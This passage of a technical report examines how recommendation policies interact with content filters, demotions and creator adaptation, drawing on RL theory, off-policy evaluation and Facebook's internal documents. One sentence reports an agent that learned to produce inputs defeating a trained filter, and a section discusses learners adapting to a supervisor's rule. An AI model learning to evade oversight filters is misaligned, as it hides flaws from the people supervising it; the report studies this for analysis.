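If the old system showed a video 1% of the time in some situation and the new policy would show it 10% of the time, the correction counts each logged showing ten times. The correction fails if the old system had no chance of showing the video, because the log then has no showings to count. Chen and colleagues were concerned with the choices of earlier policies, not with content rules, but a video that a filter removed is also missing from the log.

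### The policy proposes and the rule decides

Reinforcement learning usually treats the learner's world as a Markov decision process. At each step the learner observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state whose probability depends only on s and a. The aim is to maximise total reward, with each reward discounted by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay.

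Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a actually happens when the policy is π and the state is s. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. In a feed, the state is the user's history and situation, the action is an item, and P_A is the filter. A rule that forbids some actions has the form

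P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z if the rule allows a in state s, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to allowed actions. This is the same renormalising that a filter applies to an already trained policy.

What the policy learns then depends on the objective of the learning algorithm. Some algorithms maximise reward directly, by trying out whole policies and keeping the ones that earn most; evolution strategies and genetic algorithms work this way. The rewards they observe come from the actions that really happened, so the solution is the best policy with the rule in force. Q-learning instead estimates a value for each action in each state, and its estimates satisfy

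Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × average over next states s′ of [ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

This equation does not include P_A, and its maximum is taken over all actions, including forbidden ones. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values that would be correct if the rule did not exist, provided that the learner experiences every action in every state infinitely often.

In an invented example with discount factor γ = 0.9, a boxing clip gives a reward of 1. It could be followed by a banned fight video with a reward of 9, or by an allowed video with a reward of at most 2. A cooking clip gives a reward of 3, and its best follow-up, which is allowed, gives 4. Q-learning values the boxing clip at 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 and the cooking clip at 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6, so it picks boxing. The filter then blocks the fight video, so the boxing clip is actually worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. A method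 that maximises reward directly would pick cooking.

A version of another algorithm, Sarsa, takes the rule into account for later steps but not for the current one, because it updates its estimates with the next action that actually happened. It would correctly value the boxing clip at 2.8, but it would still propose the fight video to a user who had already watched the clip. In small simulated environments, the algorithms behaved as the theory predicts.

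A hard filter breaks the condition in the Q-learning theorem, because the learner never observes what a blocked item would have earned. A learner that accounts for the filter may still choose blocked items. It maximises the reward from what users see, so choosing a blocked item lowers its reward only if the system's response to the block earns less than the policy's other choices.

### Replacing a blocked item with an allowed one

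The simplest response is to draw again until an allowed item comes up. Suppose that each item x has its own adjustable score θ_x and that the policy picks it with probability

π(x) = exp(θ_x) / Σ exp(θ_y)

After renormalising, the mean reward J of the items that users see is

J = Σ r(x)·exp(θ_x) / Σ exp(θ_y), with both sums over allowed items only

The score θ_b of a blocked item b doesn't appear in this expression, so the gradient with respect to θ_b is zero and training doesn't change the score.

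The rejection rate can still change, because it depends on the blocked scores relative to the allowed ones. In the worked example with 24 items, the filter blocks only C, the violent video with the highest proxy reward. Training starts from equal scores with the filter in place and reaches β = 1, with the KL divergence penalty applied to what users see. The policy then ranks the allowed items exactly as it does when trained without the filter, with B and its misleading title on top. C's score stays at its starting level while B's rises, so the filter rejects 0.13% of choices, compared with 83% when the policy is trained without it. Users see the same feed in both cases, with an average true value of 0.27.

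The change is even more misleading if the platform adds the filter to a policy that has already reached β = 1 and then keeps training it to β = 2. C keeps its old high score, but the scores of B and D rise past it. The rejection rate falls from 83% to 1.3%, so a dashboard that tracked only rejections would show a steep improvement, but the true value of the feed falls from 0.27 to −0.55.

These figures assume a separate score for each item. In a neural network, items share parameters, so an update that raises the score of a boxing clip may also raise the score of a banned fight video, even though the logs contain no responses to the video.

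### Giving a blocked choice a fallback reward

A system may instead leave the slot empty or fill it with a stock item, such as a popular video. Call the reward from this fallback r₀. The mean reward is now

J = Σ π(x)·r(x) over allowed items + r₀ × (total probability of blocked items)

Raising θ_b makes the policy choose b more often, which earns r₀, and takes probability from all choices in proportion to their size, which costs J on average. The gradient is therefore

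∂J/∂θ_b = π(b) · (r₀ − J)

If the fallback earns less than the policy's average choice, training lowers the blocked item's score, regardless of the reward the item would have earned. With r₀ = 0, the policy in the worked example treats C exactly like one of the twenty dull items, which also earn nothing.

The table compares rejection rates under three ways of training to the same β. The true value of the allowed choices is the same in all three.

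| β | True value of allowed choices | Rejection rate, filter added after training | Rejection rate, trained with replacement | Rejection rate, trained with a fallback of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 51% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 83% | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| 2 | −0.55 | 98% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

When the policy is trained with the filter, it stops filling its candidate list with posts that the filter will delete, so the list is no longer too short after filtering. But the proxy reward is unchanged, and B still has the highest reward of any item that passes the filter.

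The size of the fallback matters more than one might expect. Suppose the stock item is very popular and r₀ is 6. At the start of training the average choice earns only 1, so the gradient on C is positive, and the policy learns to propose the banned video because a block leads to a profitable substitute. The rejection rate rises from 4% to about 19% at β = 0.5, stays near there at β = 1 and falls to about 10% at β = 2 as B takes over. If r₀ were above 7, more than any allowed item earns, the rate would approach 100%. (Replacement by another draw from the allowed items is the borderline case, since it earns J on average and the gradient vanishes.)

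Training that makes the policy less likely to choose items the filter catches also favours the items it misses. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained filter.

### Scoring items that never enter the logs

A model that predicts engagement, like X's, resembles Q-learning with γ = 0, where an item's value is just its expected immediate reward. If blocked items never appear in the logs, the model has to score them by extrapolating from the items that do appear.

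The worked example shows how fragile this can be. Suppose the model predicts proxy reward as a weighted sum of usefulness u, violence b and misleadingness c, and trains on everything except C. Item A fixes the weight of u at 1, and B then fixes the weight of c at 1. Only D, which has a low but non-zero value of b, gives the model any information about violence. D earns 6, so the model gives b a weight of 1 and correctly predicts 9 for C. At β = 1 the filter rejects 83% of choices, the same share as if the model had trained on C.

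Any error in the measurement of D is multiplied by seven in the prediction for C, because C has seven times as much b as D. If D appears to earn 5, one point too low, the weight of b becomes 0 and the prediction for C drops to 2. If D appears to earn 7, one point too high, the weight becomes 2 and the prediction rises to 16. At β = 1, the rejection rate is about 0.5% with the low measurement and over 99.9% with the high one. More data on allowed items without violence would not reduce the error in D's measurement.

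Research on evaluating recommenders from logs treats the gap as a problem of support. *CASP* assumes that whenever a new policy might use some combination of candidate generator and item, the logging policy had some chance of using it too. To measure how heavily a policy leans on rarely logged combinations, the paper defines a support burden:

burden = average over requests of Σ (new probability)² / (logged probability)

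A policy identical to the logging policy has a burden of 1. If a policy chooses an item half the time and the logging policy chose it 1% of the time, that item alone adds 0.5² / 0.01 = 25 to the burden. The variance of the standard reweighted estimate of a policy's value is at most proportional to the burden divided by the number of logged interactions, so 25 times the burden can require 25 times the data for the same precision. *CASP* selects the policy with the highest estimated value after subtracting a multiple of the burden.

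In *CASP*'s test on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, the two selection methods with the highest estimated values (0.898 and 0.888) chose policies that put 64 to 66% of their probability on choices the logging system could never have made. *CASP* chose policies with an estimated value of 0.831 that put almost no probability on such choices. Common diagnostics did not reveal the problem. The largest importance weight was about 78 for every method, and the effective sample size was higher for the policies that relied on these choices, because both measures are calculated only from choices that appear in the log. MovieLens does not record what users were shown, so the test used a simulated logging system, and the values are estimates, not measured outcomes.

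The lack of data on blocked items does less harm than this suggests if the content filter stays in place. Neither the old system nor the new one can show a blocked item, so estimating the value of the filtered feed requires no data about it. The gap starts to matter when the platform relaxes a rule, because the newly allowed posts enter the ranking with scores that have never been tested against user behaviour, and an overestimate can put them at the top. It also matters when the rejection rate is used as evidence about the proxy, since the rate depends directly on those untested scores.

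### Training an early stage on what survives a later one

In a cascade, engineers can train the early stage on the reward that users generate after the later stages have acted. More often, they have judged candidate generators by retrieval metrics computed on curated or heuristically labelled data. Wang, Shi and colleagues point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* that these metrics don't always reflect a generator's effect on users or on the business. *CASP* proves that for any score that rates generators without regard to what the next stage does with their candidates, there is a recommendation problem in which the loss equals the entire range of the reward.

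Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Learning in Two-stage Recommender Systems*, trained the candidate generator with the later stage in view. The probability that the whole system shows item a is

π(a) = Σ over candidate sets S of early(S) × late(a | S)

One method estimates the value of a new generator by weighting each logged reward by the ratio of the new generator's probability π(a) to the old one's. It adjusts only the generator, which is the early stage, and keeps the later stage fixed. In *CASP*'s harder simulations, a method of this kind reached an average value of 0.722, against 0.677 for one that chose the generator by a separate score. On MovieLens, however, the weighting method was unstable and picked 13 different policies in 20 repetitions.

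Gupta, Liao and de Rijke (2025), in *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, object to keeping the later stage fixed because its training data came from the old generator, so it may rank a new generator's candidates poorly. They alternated between updating the two stages. With 500 candidates and the largest of their click logs, this scored 0.504 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.489 for stages trained independently. If a content filter is a trained classifier, its input shifts in the same way when the policy changes. Alternating updates can't be used to correct this, though, because a filter that trains on the recommender's reward is no longer fixed.

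The most detailed study of training through a fixed later stage is by Kiyohara, Curmei and colleagues (2026), in *Credit-assigned Policy Gradient for Early Stage Retrieval in Two-stage Ranking*. The basic policy gradient is

gradient = average of r × ∇ log early(S)

The system draws a candidate set S, the later stage shows the user an item from it, and the user's response gives the reward r. Training then raises the probability of drawing S in proportion to r. This doesn't require knowing how the later stage works, as long as that stage stays the same.

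The estimated gradient is extremely noisy because each request samples just one of a huge number of possible candidate sets. A stock of 1,000 items has about 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of ten. Much of the noise comes from crediting items that did not contribute to the reward. If the set contains a recipe, a quiz and a news report, and the user sees only the recipe and enjoys it, the update makes all three more likely to be chosen in future. A post that the filter deleted can become more likely in the same way. This effect averages out over many updates, but it may not in a short training run.

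Kiyohara and colleagues' remedy gives credit only to the item that users responded to:

gradient = average of r × ∇ log (probability that a is in the candidate set)

Here a is the item shown, and the probability covers every set that contains it. The policy therefore has to learn about each item rather than each possible set of items, which leaves far fewer things to learn about. This introduces some bias, because the formula leaves out how the other candidates affect a's chance of getting through the filter.

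They prove that this bias does no serious damage if the later stage is reasonably well aligned with the reward. Let late(x) be the average chance that the later stage shows x once the early stage has nominated it, and q(x) the expected reward, which must be positive. The method learns to rank the K best items above all others if

late(j) / late(k) < q(k) / q(j)

for every item k among the best K and every item j outside them. If k earns twice as much as j, the later stage may favour j by anything less than two to one. Even a later stage that picks at random meets the condition.

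Kiyohara and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated users and 1,000 items, with a later stage that knew the true expected rewards. With 20 candidates, the basic method failed numerically before training ended. A simplified version, which treats candidates as independent draws, scored 7.88 after 50,000 steps and 8.74 after 500,000. The credit-assigned method scored 8.39 and 8.70, so it learned faster but finished slightly behind. When the later stage preferred the worst candidates, the credit-assigned method finished at 1.00, about the lowest score possible. The researchers take this to confirm their condition, but the basic versions did hardly better, at 1.07 and 1.08, so the failure can't be due to credit assignment alone.

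The real data came from KuaiRec, which covers 1,411 users and 3,326 videos. The reward is watch time divided by video length. With 200 candidates, the credit-assigned method led by 7.10 to 5.92 early in training, but its lead at the end, 8.32 to 8.26, was insignificant. With 50 candidates, it again led early but finished clearly behind, at 7.19 against 7.91.

In all these tests the later stage is a ranker that pursues the same reward as the early stage, picks at random or works against that reward. A content filter ignores reward and gives some items no chance of being shown. If a blocked item is among the K most engaging, late(k) is zero and the condition fails. This failure is harmless here, because it only means that the policy doesn't learn to nominate a post that users will never see. According to the proof, the method ranks items by late(x) × q(x). With a hard filter, this product is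 zero for blocked items, and the allowed items are ranked by engagement if the rest of the later stage treats them alike. Kiyohara and colleagues don't discuss content rules, so applying their result to filters is an inference.

The simplest form of their gradient also matches the fallback formula. A blocked item is never shown, so each positive reward lowers its score slightly, by π(b) × J on average, as a fallback of zero would. If engineers first subtract the mean reward from every r, a standard way to reduce noise, the average change in the blocked item's score is zero and the policy behaves as it does under replacement. A choice made for technical reasons can therefore determine whether the policy learns to stop recommending blocked items.

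Training through the filter helps with the nomination losses that Hron and colleagues identified. If the policy in the worked example nominates only two items, they are now B and D instead of C and B. A re-ranker that knew the true values could then show D, worth 2, instead of B, worth −1. But a re-ranker that ranks by engagement would still show B. The reward is still engagement, even though it is measured after the filter. A faster training method therefore reaches the point of over-optimisation sooner.

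### Using the rejection rate as a warning

A rejection rate that rises with optimisation is good evidence of a faulty proxy if the policy's scores reflect how engaging the blocked items are. The scores do reflect this when the policy was trained on data from before the filter existed. A platform that has enforced its rules for years has little of that data left, so the meaning of the rate depends on how the system handled blocked choices during training.

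Under replacement, a falling rate gives no information about the proxy. A sudden rise is more useful because training tends to push the rate down. If neither the rules nor the uploads have changed, the likely cause is an update to shared parameters that raised the scores of blocked items along with those of allowed ones.

When the fallback reward is low, the policy learns which items the filter blocks, so the block rate approaches zero however poor the proxy is. If the rate rises, engineers should check whether the fallback has become more rewarding than the average recommendation. A model trained only on logs without blocked items has to extrapolate to those items, and errors in doing so can produce either a high or a low block rate. Engagement with posts before the filter caught them could provide some of the missing data, but these posts took the longest to detect and may not resemble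 other blocked posts.

Langlois and Everitt consider a learner that ignores the supervisor's rule arguably preferable to one that adapts to it. The learner that ignores the rule earns less reward, but its repeated blocked attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious. The equivalent for a recommender would be to keep the filter out of the training objective and accept a high rejection rate, which requires longer candidate lists. The policy would still need some data on how users respond to forbidden content, and a filter that works well leaves almost none.

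## Demoted posts, missed violations and content made to fit the rules

A filter that removes every forbidden item is an idealisation. Platforms often demote posts instead of removing them, and their classifiers miss some violations. People who post also learn what gets through, and can do so even if engineers never retrain the policy.

### When half a score is still the highest

Suppose a post has a ranking score of s and a content rule multiplies it by d, a number between 0 and 1. The post still beats a rival with score t whenever

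s × d > t

With d = 0.5, a post scoring 500 falls to 250 and drops below a rival scoring 300, while a post scoring 5,000 falls to 2,500 and stays above that rival. The effect of the same demotion therefore depends on how widely scores vary, which the content rule does not control.

*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses internal company documents to show how Facebook's demotion of bad posts could fail. The average post scored a few hundred. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as high as a billion. When the company's systems judged a post to be bad, Facebook could halve its score, which pushed most such posts far down the feed. But a post with a billion points kept half a billion and could still appear at the top. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." The documents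 came from the Facebook Papers, a collection of more than 1,300 files disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen, as Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues explain in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*.

Reducing a score from s to t takes log₂(s / t) halvings, or 21.7 to go from a billion to 300. The post would still have 477 points after 21 halvings and would drop below 300, to 238, on the 22nd. Merrill and Oremus don't report how many views these posts received, so the size of the damage is unknown.

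In the worked example, whether a demotion works under strong optimisation depends on whether it lowers the item's score below that of the best allowed item. The violent video C has a proxy reward of 9, and the best allowed item, B, has 7. Halving C's score to 4.5 works almost as well as removing C once the policy is strongly optimised. At β = 2 the average true value is −0.58, compared with −0.55 under the hard filter. Cutting C's score by only a fifth leaves it at 7.2, just above B. At β = 1 this milder demotion still raises the average true value from −4.10 to −2.08, but as β increases further, C dominates the feed again and the average falls to −5, as if there were no rule.

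Facebook's next changes were mostly to the score itself. In April 2019 it began demoting posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions, but the documents don't show what effect this had. In September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook capped the weight on live video, which could previously reach 600, at 60. This cap limits only one component of the score, and Merrill and Oremus mention no cap on the total.

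A later fault suggests that demotions had been effective on ordinary posts. In October 2021 Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) reports that an internal document called it a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential risks over six months, and that views of the affected posts rose by as much as 30%. Carpenter (2022) notes in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* that the fault promoted posts that the system should have demoted. The 30% therefore probably overstates the effect of demotion, because it compares demotion with promotion rather than with unchanged scores.

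### Caps, ranks and removal

A platform can limit a demoted post's score by capping all scores before it demotes. If no score can exceed M and demotion multiplies scores by d, a demoted post scores at most d × M and can't outrank a post that scores higher than that. To keep halved posts from outranking rivals at 300, the cap has to be 600 or less, since a cap of 1,000 would allow halved posts to score up to 500. But a lower cap makes more posts tie at the top, and the ranking loses whatever information it had about which of them users would prefer.

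Demoting by rank avoids this. A rule that moves a post down 200 places has the same effect on a post that scored 400 points as on one that scored a billion, if both started in first place. It also avoids promoting a post by mistake, which can happen when a rule multiplies scores. A weighted sum with negative weights can be negative, and halving a score of −4 raises it to −2. But the effect of a rank rule depends on how many posts are available. A user with only 150 would see the demoted post at the end of the feed, while a user with thousands would probably never reach it.

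Of these methods, only removal works at any score and for any length of feed. It also does the most harm when the classifier is wrong, so platforms use demotion where they are unsure. *Facebook news feed downranking integrity bug* describes how Facebook demotes posts that come close to breaking its rules, as well as posts that its systems flag as possible violations but that still need human review. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025), how far a post is demoted may depend on how confident the company is and how often the poster has broken the rules before.

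However, confidence that a post is a violation is separate from the post's ranking score. If a demotion grows only with confidence, it reduces an extreme score by the same factor as an ordinary one, even though many people will see the post with the extreme score. A demotion designed to limit harm would also have to grow with the score, an adjustment that caps and rank rules don't need.

Meta has since narrowed its use of demotion. In January 2025 its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the company demoted too much content that its systems only predicted might break the rules. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* quotes his statement that Meta was dropping most of these demotions and would require greater confidence for the rest. According to Meta's *Lowering distribution of problematic content*, users can also turn many demotions off entirely,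 and those rules then no longer limit what the recommender can show them.

Heavier demotion also has drawbacks. After 2021 Meta demoted all content on "sensitive" topics more harshly. The Washington Times (2023), citing a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents, reported that views of content from news publishers such as CNN and Fox News declined, while user complaints about misinformation grew. According to an internal analysis, heavy demotions would come at a "high and inefficient cost". Demoting a whole topic reduces the reach of reliable reporting as well as rumours, so the share of false posts among the political posts a user still sees may not fall.

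### How selection magnifies a classifier's misses

Now suppose that the filter removes everything it recognises as a violation but doesn't recognise everything. In an invented example, 1% of posts break a rule. The policy is 20 times as likely to rank a violating post highly as a harmless one, and the filter catches 90% of violations without any false alarms. Violations then make up

(0.01 × 20 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 20 × 0.1 + 0.99) = 2.0%

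of what users see. If the policy chose at random, the same filter would leave 0.1%. The filter still does a great deal, since without it the share would be 16.8%. But the filtered feed contains twice the share of violations found in the unfiltered stock.

The relationship is simpler in odds:

odds of a violation in the feed = odds in the stock × selection factor × miss rate

The selection factor here is 20 and the miss rate is 10%. If violations attract clicks, stronger optimisation for engagement raises the selection factor, and the filter does not adjust. To bring the share back to 0.1%, engineers would have to cut the miss rate to 0.5%, so that the filter catches 99.5% of violations instead of 90%.

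Selection also makes the filter look more accurate. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts. Among 10,000 random posts, it removes 90 violations and 495 harmless posts, so 85% of its removals are mistakes. The posts that the policy ranks highly contain 20 times as many violations for the same number of harmless posts. Among these, the filter removes 1,800 violations for every 495 harmless posts, so only 22% of its removals are mistakes. This assumes that wrongly flagged posts are no more engaging than other harmless ones. A platform that judged the filter by the share of its removals that were mistakes would think it was improving as the policy became more aggressive, even though more violations were reaching users.

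The calculation so far treats all violations alike, although the ones that the filter misses may be the most engaging. Suppose that nine violations in ten are obvious and the tenth is disguised, for example as satire or as a news report. The filter catches every obvious violation and no disguised one, so it still catches 90% overall. If the disguised posts are 60 times as likely as harmless posts to rank highly, and the average for all violations is still 20, the share in the feed rises from 2.0% to

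(0.001 × 60) / (0.001 × 60 + 0.99) = 5.7%

This filter catches only 70% of violations when each violating post is weighted by how often the policy would show it. A catch rate measured on uploads can therefore be much higher than the rate that matters to users. Training the policy with the filter in place may widen the gap. Outsiders can't measure the gap at X, which has withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

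Catch rates also differ between countries and languages. An internal Facebook memo, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, acknowledges gaps in fact-checking and classifier coverage in countries the company considered at risk of violence. It says the classifier for civic content (politics and public affairs) did not have high coverage in many of them. In the invented example, violations would rise to 9.2% of the feed if the filter caught half of them instead of 90%.

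Facebook's staff proposed to fill the gaps with rules that don't examine content. One would reduce the distribution of posts that had been reshared two or more times in a chain, and another would slow down posts that were moving quickly from one resharer to the next. According to the memo, such measures had the highest recall, catching the largest share of content that could lead to violence in crises such as those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. The team was judging measures it had developed itself, but the claim is plausible because a rule about resharing works equally well in every language. Such a rule also slows down harmless posts that spread in the same way.

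A platform can choose how many violations it misses by moving the classifier's threshold. Requiring more confidence before acting, as Meta said in 2025 it would for demotions, reduces false alarms but increases misses. If a higher threshold lowered the catch rate in the example from 90% to 80%, the share of violations in the feed would nearly double, from 2.0% to 3.9%. The change may still be worthwhile if the false alarms were doing more harm, but each extra miss does more harm as the selection factor grows, so a threshold that is right for a chronological feed may be far too lenient for one ranked by predicted engagement.

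### Content just inside the rules

A perfect classifier would still let through posts that the rules only just allow, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, has claimed that these are some of the most engaging. *Facebook news feed downranking integrity bug* quotes him as saying in 2018 that company research suggested people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, "no matter where we draw the lines", even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

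The claim can hold even if the line itself does not attract people. If engagement rises with how violent or provocative a post is, the most engaging posts left after any cut-off will be those closest to it. A stricter rule removes those posts and makes slightly milder ones the most engaging. This limits over-optimisation at the level of single posts, since the worst post that users can see is now milder. But the proxy still gives the highest reward to the permitted posts closest to the line. If people do regret seeing such posts, proxy reward and true value diverge most among the posts that the policy most tends to recommend.

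Zuckerberg proposed to reduce distribution progressively as content approaches the line, so that the most provocative permitted posts would reach the fewest people. This requires the demotion to fall faster, in percentage terms, than engagement rises. In an invented example, engagement doubles between a harmless post and one at the line. The table shows engagement multiplied by the demotion factor, a rough measure of reach:

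| Position of the post | No demotion | Demotion rising steadily to 50% at the line | Demotion rising steadily to 100% at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Halfway to the line | 150 | 112.5 | 75 |
| At the line | 200 | 100 | 0 |

Halving the reach of posts at the line only moves the point of greatest reach to halfway. The steeper demotion makes the harmless post the best choice for a creator who wants to be seen. If the demotion instead began abruptly at some threshold, posts just short of that threshold would get the most reach.

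Gradual demotion is harder for a classifier than removal, because it has to estimate how far a post is from the line between allowed and banned content, not just which side the post is on. Posts whose distance it overestimates are demoted too little and tend to rank above the rest, so these errors are concentrated among the posts that users see. The scheme also multiplies scores, so without a cap it would have the same weakness as Facebook's civic demotions.

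In January 2019, YouTube announced a similar policy of recommending fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, such as those promoting fake miracle cures or claiming that the earth is flat. People could still find the videos through search or subscriptions. In December 2019, the company said that it had made more than 30 changes and that US watch time of such videos from recommendations had dropped by 70% on average, counting only channels that viewers did not subscribe to.

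Outsiders could not verify this figure because YouTube decided which videos counted as borderline and did not publish a list of them. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) came closest in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*. They tracked the recommendations YouTube made next to videos from more than a thousand channels and used their own classifier to identify conspiracy theories. Recommendations of conspiracy videos fell sharply in the first months after the announcement, then partly recovered, ending about 40% less common than before it. The researchers counted recommendations to users who were not logged in, whereas YouTube measured watch time, and conspiracy videos are only one kind of borderline content, so the two figures are compatible. Together they make it likely that the reduction was real, although its size is uncertain.

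Facebook's demotions have been harder to check. When the company published a list of what it demotes in 2021, its head of integrity policy, Jason Hirsch, said that details of how it demotes different types of post would stay private "for adversarial reasons" (Press Gazette, *Facebook shares publisher dos and don’ts to avoid content demotion*). New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* notes that a demoted post might land at the very bottom of the feed or somewhere in the middle, where a user who keeps scrolling would still find it. The list also changes. According to Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, the company stopped demoting links to domains it suspected of cloaking (showing one page to reviewers and another to users) in September 2022.

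### Creators as a second optimiser

Hirsch's reason for secrecy was that people would use the details to get round the rules. Creators want to be seen, and they can experiment, watch how many people respond and do more of what works. Even if a platform froze its learned policy, creators would keep optimising for the same proxy reward within the same content rules.

Rewarding reactions can encourage very simple tricks. Silverman and Huang (2017) announced in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* that Facebook would demote posts that goad people into reacting, such as those asking every Aries to press "like". Facebook's teams had reviewed and categorised hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model to detect engagement bait. Yet until 2020 a comment of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and Merrill and Oremus describe such comments as a common way to game the ranking. The engagement-bait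 rule addressed one way of collecting reactions but did not remove the reward for them.

Adaptation that takes more effort changes what people write about. In 2018 Facebook reweighted its feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz, describes an internal points system in which a like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His example was a BuzzFeed list about white people that drew 16,000 comments, many from readers who criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's videos and articles about animals and self-care struggled to find an audience.

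Political parties reported the same pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the new ranking. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are self-reports by people with an interest in the ranking; BuzzFeed, for example, had just lost 13% of its traffic. But the complaints came from both publishers and politicians, in several countries, and Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion. An attack on an opponent usually breaks no content rule, so a filter would not have prevented most of this change.

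Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, give a model of how creators divide their effort. Two producers compete for one user, and the platform ranks their items by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours, such as clicks and likes. Each producer can spend effort to make a behaviour more likely, for instance by writing a clickbait title. The cost rises with the square of the effort and is higher for behaviours that are hard to manipulate. At equilibrium, both producers put the same effort into each behaviour j:

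effort on j = f × (weight of j) / (cost of manipulating j)

Here f measures how much a small change in score alters the chance of ranking first, and it is the same for all behaviours. If a click has twice the weight of a like and is half as hard to manipulate, it attracts four times as much effort.

Since both producers exert the same effort, it cancels out in the ranking. The better item is as likely to come first as it would be with no manipulation, and only the producers lose, because their effort gains them nothing. This result assumes that each item's true value is fixed. But a misleading title can waste a viewer's time, and a political party that turns negative changes the content itself. In such cases, equal effort by both sides leaves the order unchanged but makes both items worse.

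The formula also implies, though Milli and colleagues don't discuss it, that a rule making one tactic prohibitively difficult would reduce total manipulation. In the formula, effort on one tactic doesn't affect how hard the others are, so effort on the forbidden tactic falls to zero and effort on the others stays the same. But a creator with fixed working hours can move the time saved to an allowed tactic. Whether a filter reduces manipulation or only redirects it depends largely on which case applies, and a professional publisher with a fixed staff is probably closer to the second.

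### Rewriting content for a fixed ranker

The clearest test of adaptation to a frozen ranker is a simulation in *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026). The ranker is a language model that orders documents in answer to a query, as an AI search engine might. The researchers used 20 queries in each of six areas (retail, video games, books, web search, news and debate), with five to ten documents per query, and ran 20 rounds of adaptation with five random seeds.

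In each round the ranker orders the documents for every query five times, with the input shuffled, and the results are averaged. A simple statistical model then selects the five features that best predict whether a document is in the top 10%. It chooses from 25 features, including length, readability, number of citations and similarity to the query. A second language model rewrites each document outside the top 10% with an average probability of 29%, making it resemble the top 10% on those five features without changing its factual claims. A third model, from another company, scores documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness at five points in the run.

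The main measure is the rank correlation between a document's closeness to the winning profile and its quality score. It fell in all six areas between the first and last round, by 0.018 for books, 0.107 for web search and 0.068 on average. These falls are small in absolute terms, but the correlations started out weak. The correlation fell from 0.164 to 0.060 for news and from 0.110 to 0.063 for retail.

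Rewriting alone might have caused this, so the researchers repeated the simulation in three areas with randomly chosen targets:

| Area | Change in correlation, targets taken from winners | Change in correlation, random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

The random targets produced much smaller falls or none, which suggests that most of the decline came from imitating highly ranked content. In news, about a third of the decline might have happened without that imitation.

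Average quality did not clearly fall. It stayed nearly the same in several areas and rose in retail. So the simulation shows a stage before over-optimisation, in which a feature profile becomes a weaker indicator of quality. In a human check of the quality scores, people's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the model's, which is reassuring but not conclusive.

Gao, Su and colleagues did not include a content filter in their simulation, but one would probably have had little to remove. In an audit of 3,472 rewrites, another model found invented information in 3.4% and missing citations in 2.3%, and 93% passed every check. The documents adapted to the ranker almost entirely within the rules set for them. Unlike a real feed, the simulation has no users, personalisation or retraining, and its creators receive a much clearer signal of what works than real ones do. Real creators would probably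 adapt more slowly, but they have longer than the simulation's 20 rounds and can plan ahead.

### Penalties that improve what creators make

Creators' adaptation can also help the platform if the rule penalises the right thing. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, study a platform that recommends one creator to one user at each step and learns from past quality whom to recommend. A creator gains 1 when recommended and loses pᶜ by making content with effort p, where c is at least 1. Creators also consider future payoffs, discounted by a factor δ below 1 for each later step.

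They prove that standard learning algorithms drive effort towards zero. These algorithms learn more and more slowly so that they can settle on good choices, which means that one good post hardly changes a creator's future recommendations. Suppose costs are quadratic (c = 2), δ is 0.9 and the learning rate at step t is 1/√t. Far from the end of the game, effort can't exceed about

(1/√t) × δ / (1 − δ)

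which is 0.09 after 10,000 steps and 0.009 after a million. The platform in this model learns from users' actual utility, so quality collapses even though the proxy is perfect.

The remedy borrows from content moderation. The platform keeps the same learning algorithm but permanently stops recommending any creator whose effort ever drops below a threshold q. Staying eligible costs qᶜ now and brings an equal share of the recommendations at the next step, worth δ/P with P creators. They therefore prefer to comply as long as

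qᶜ < δ / P

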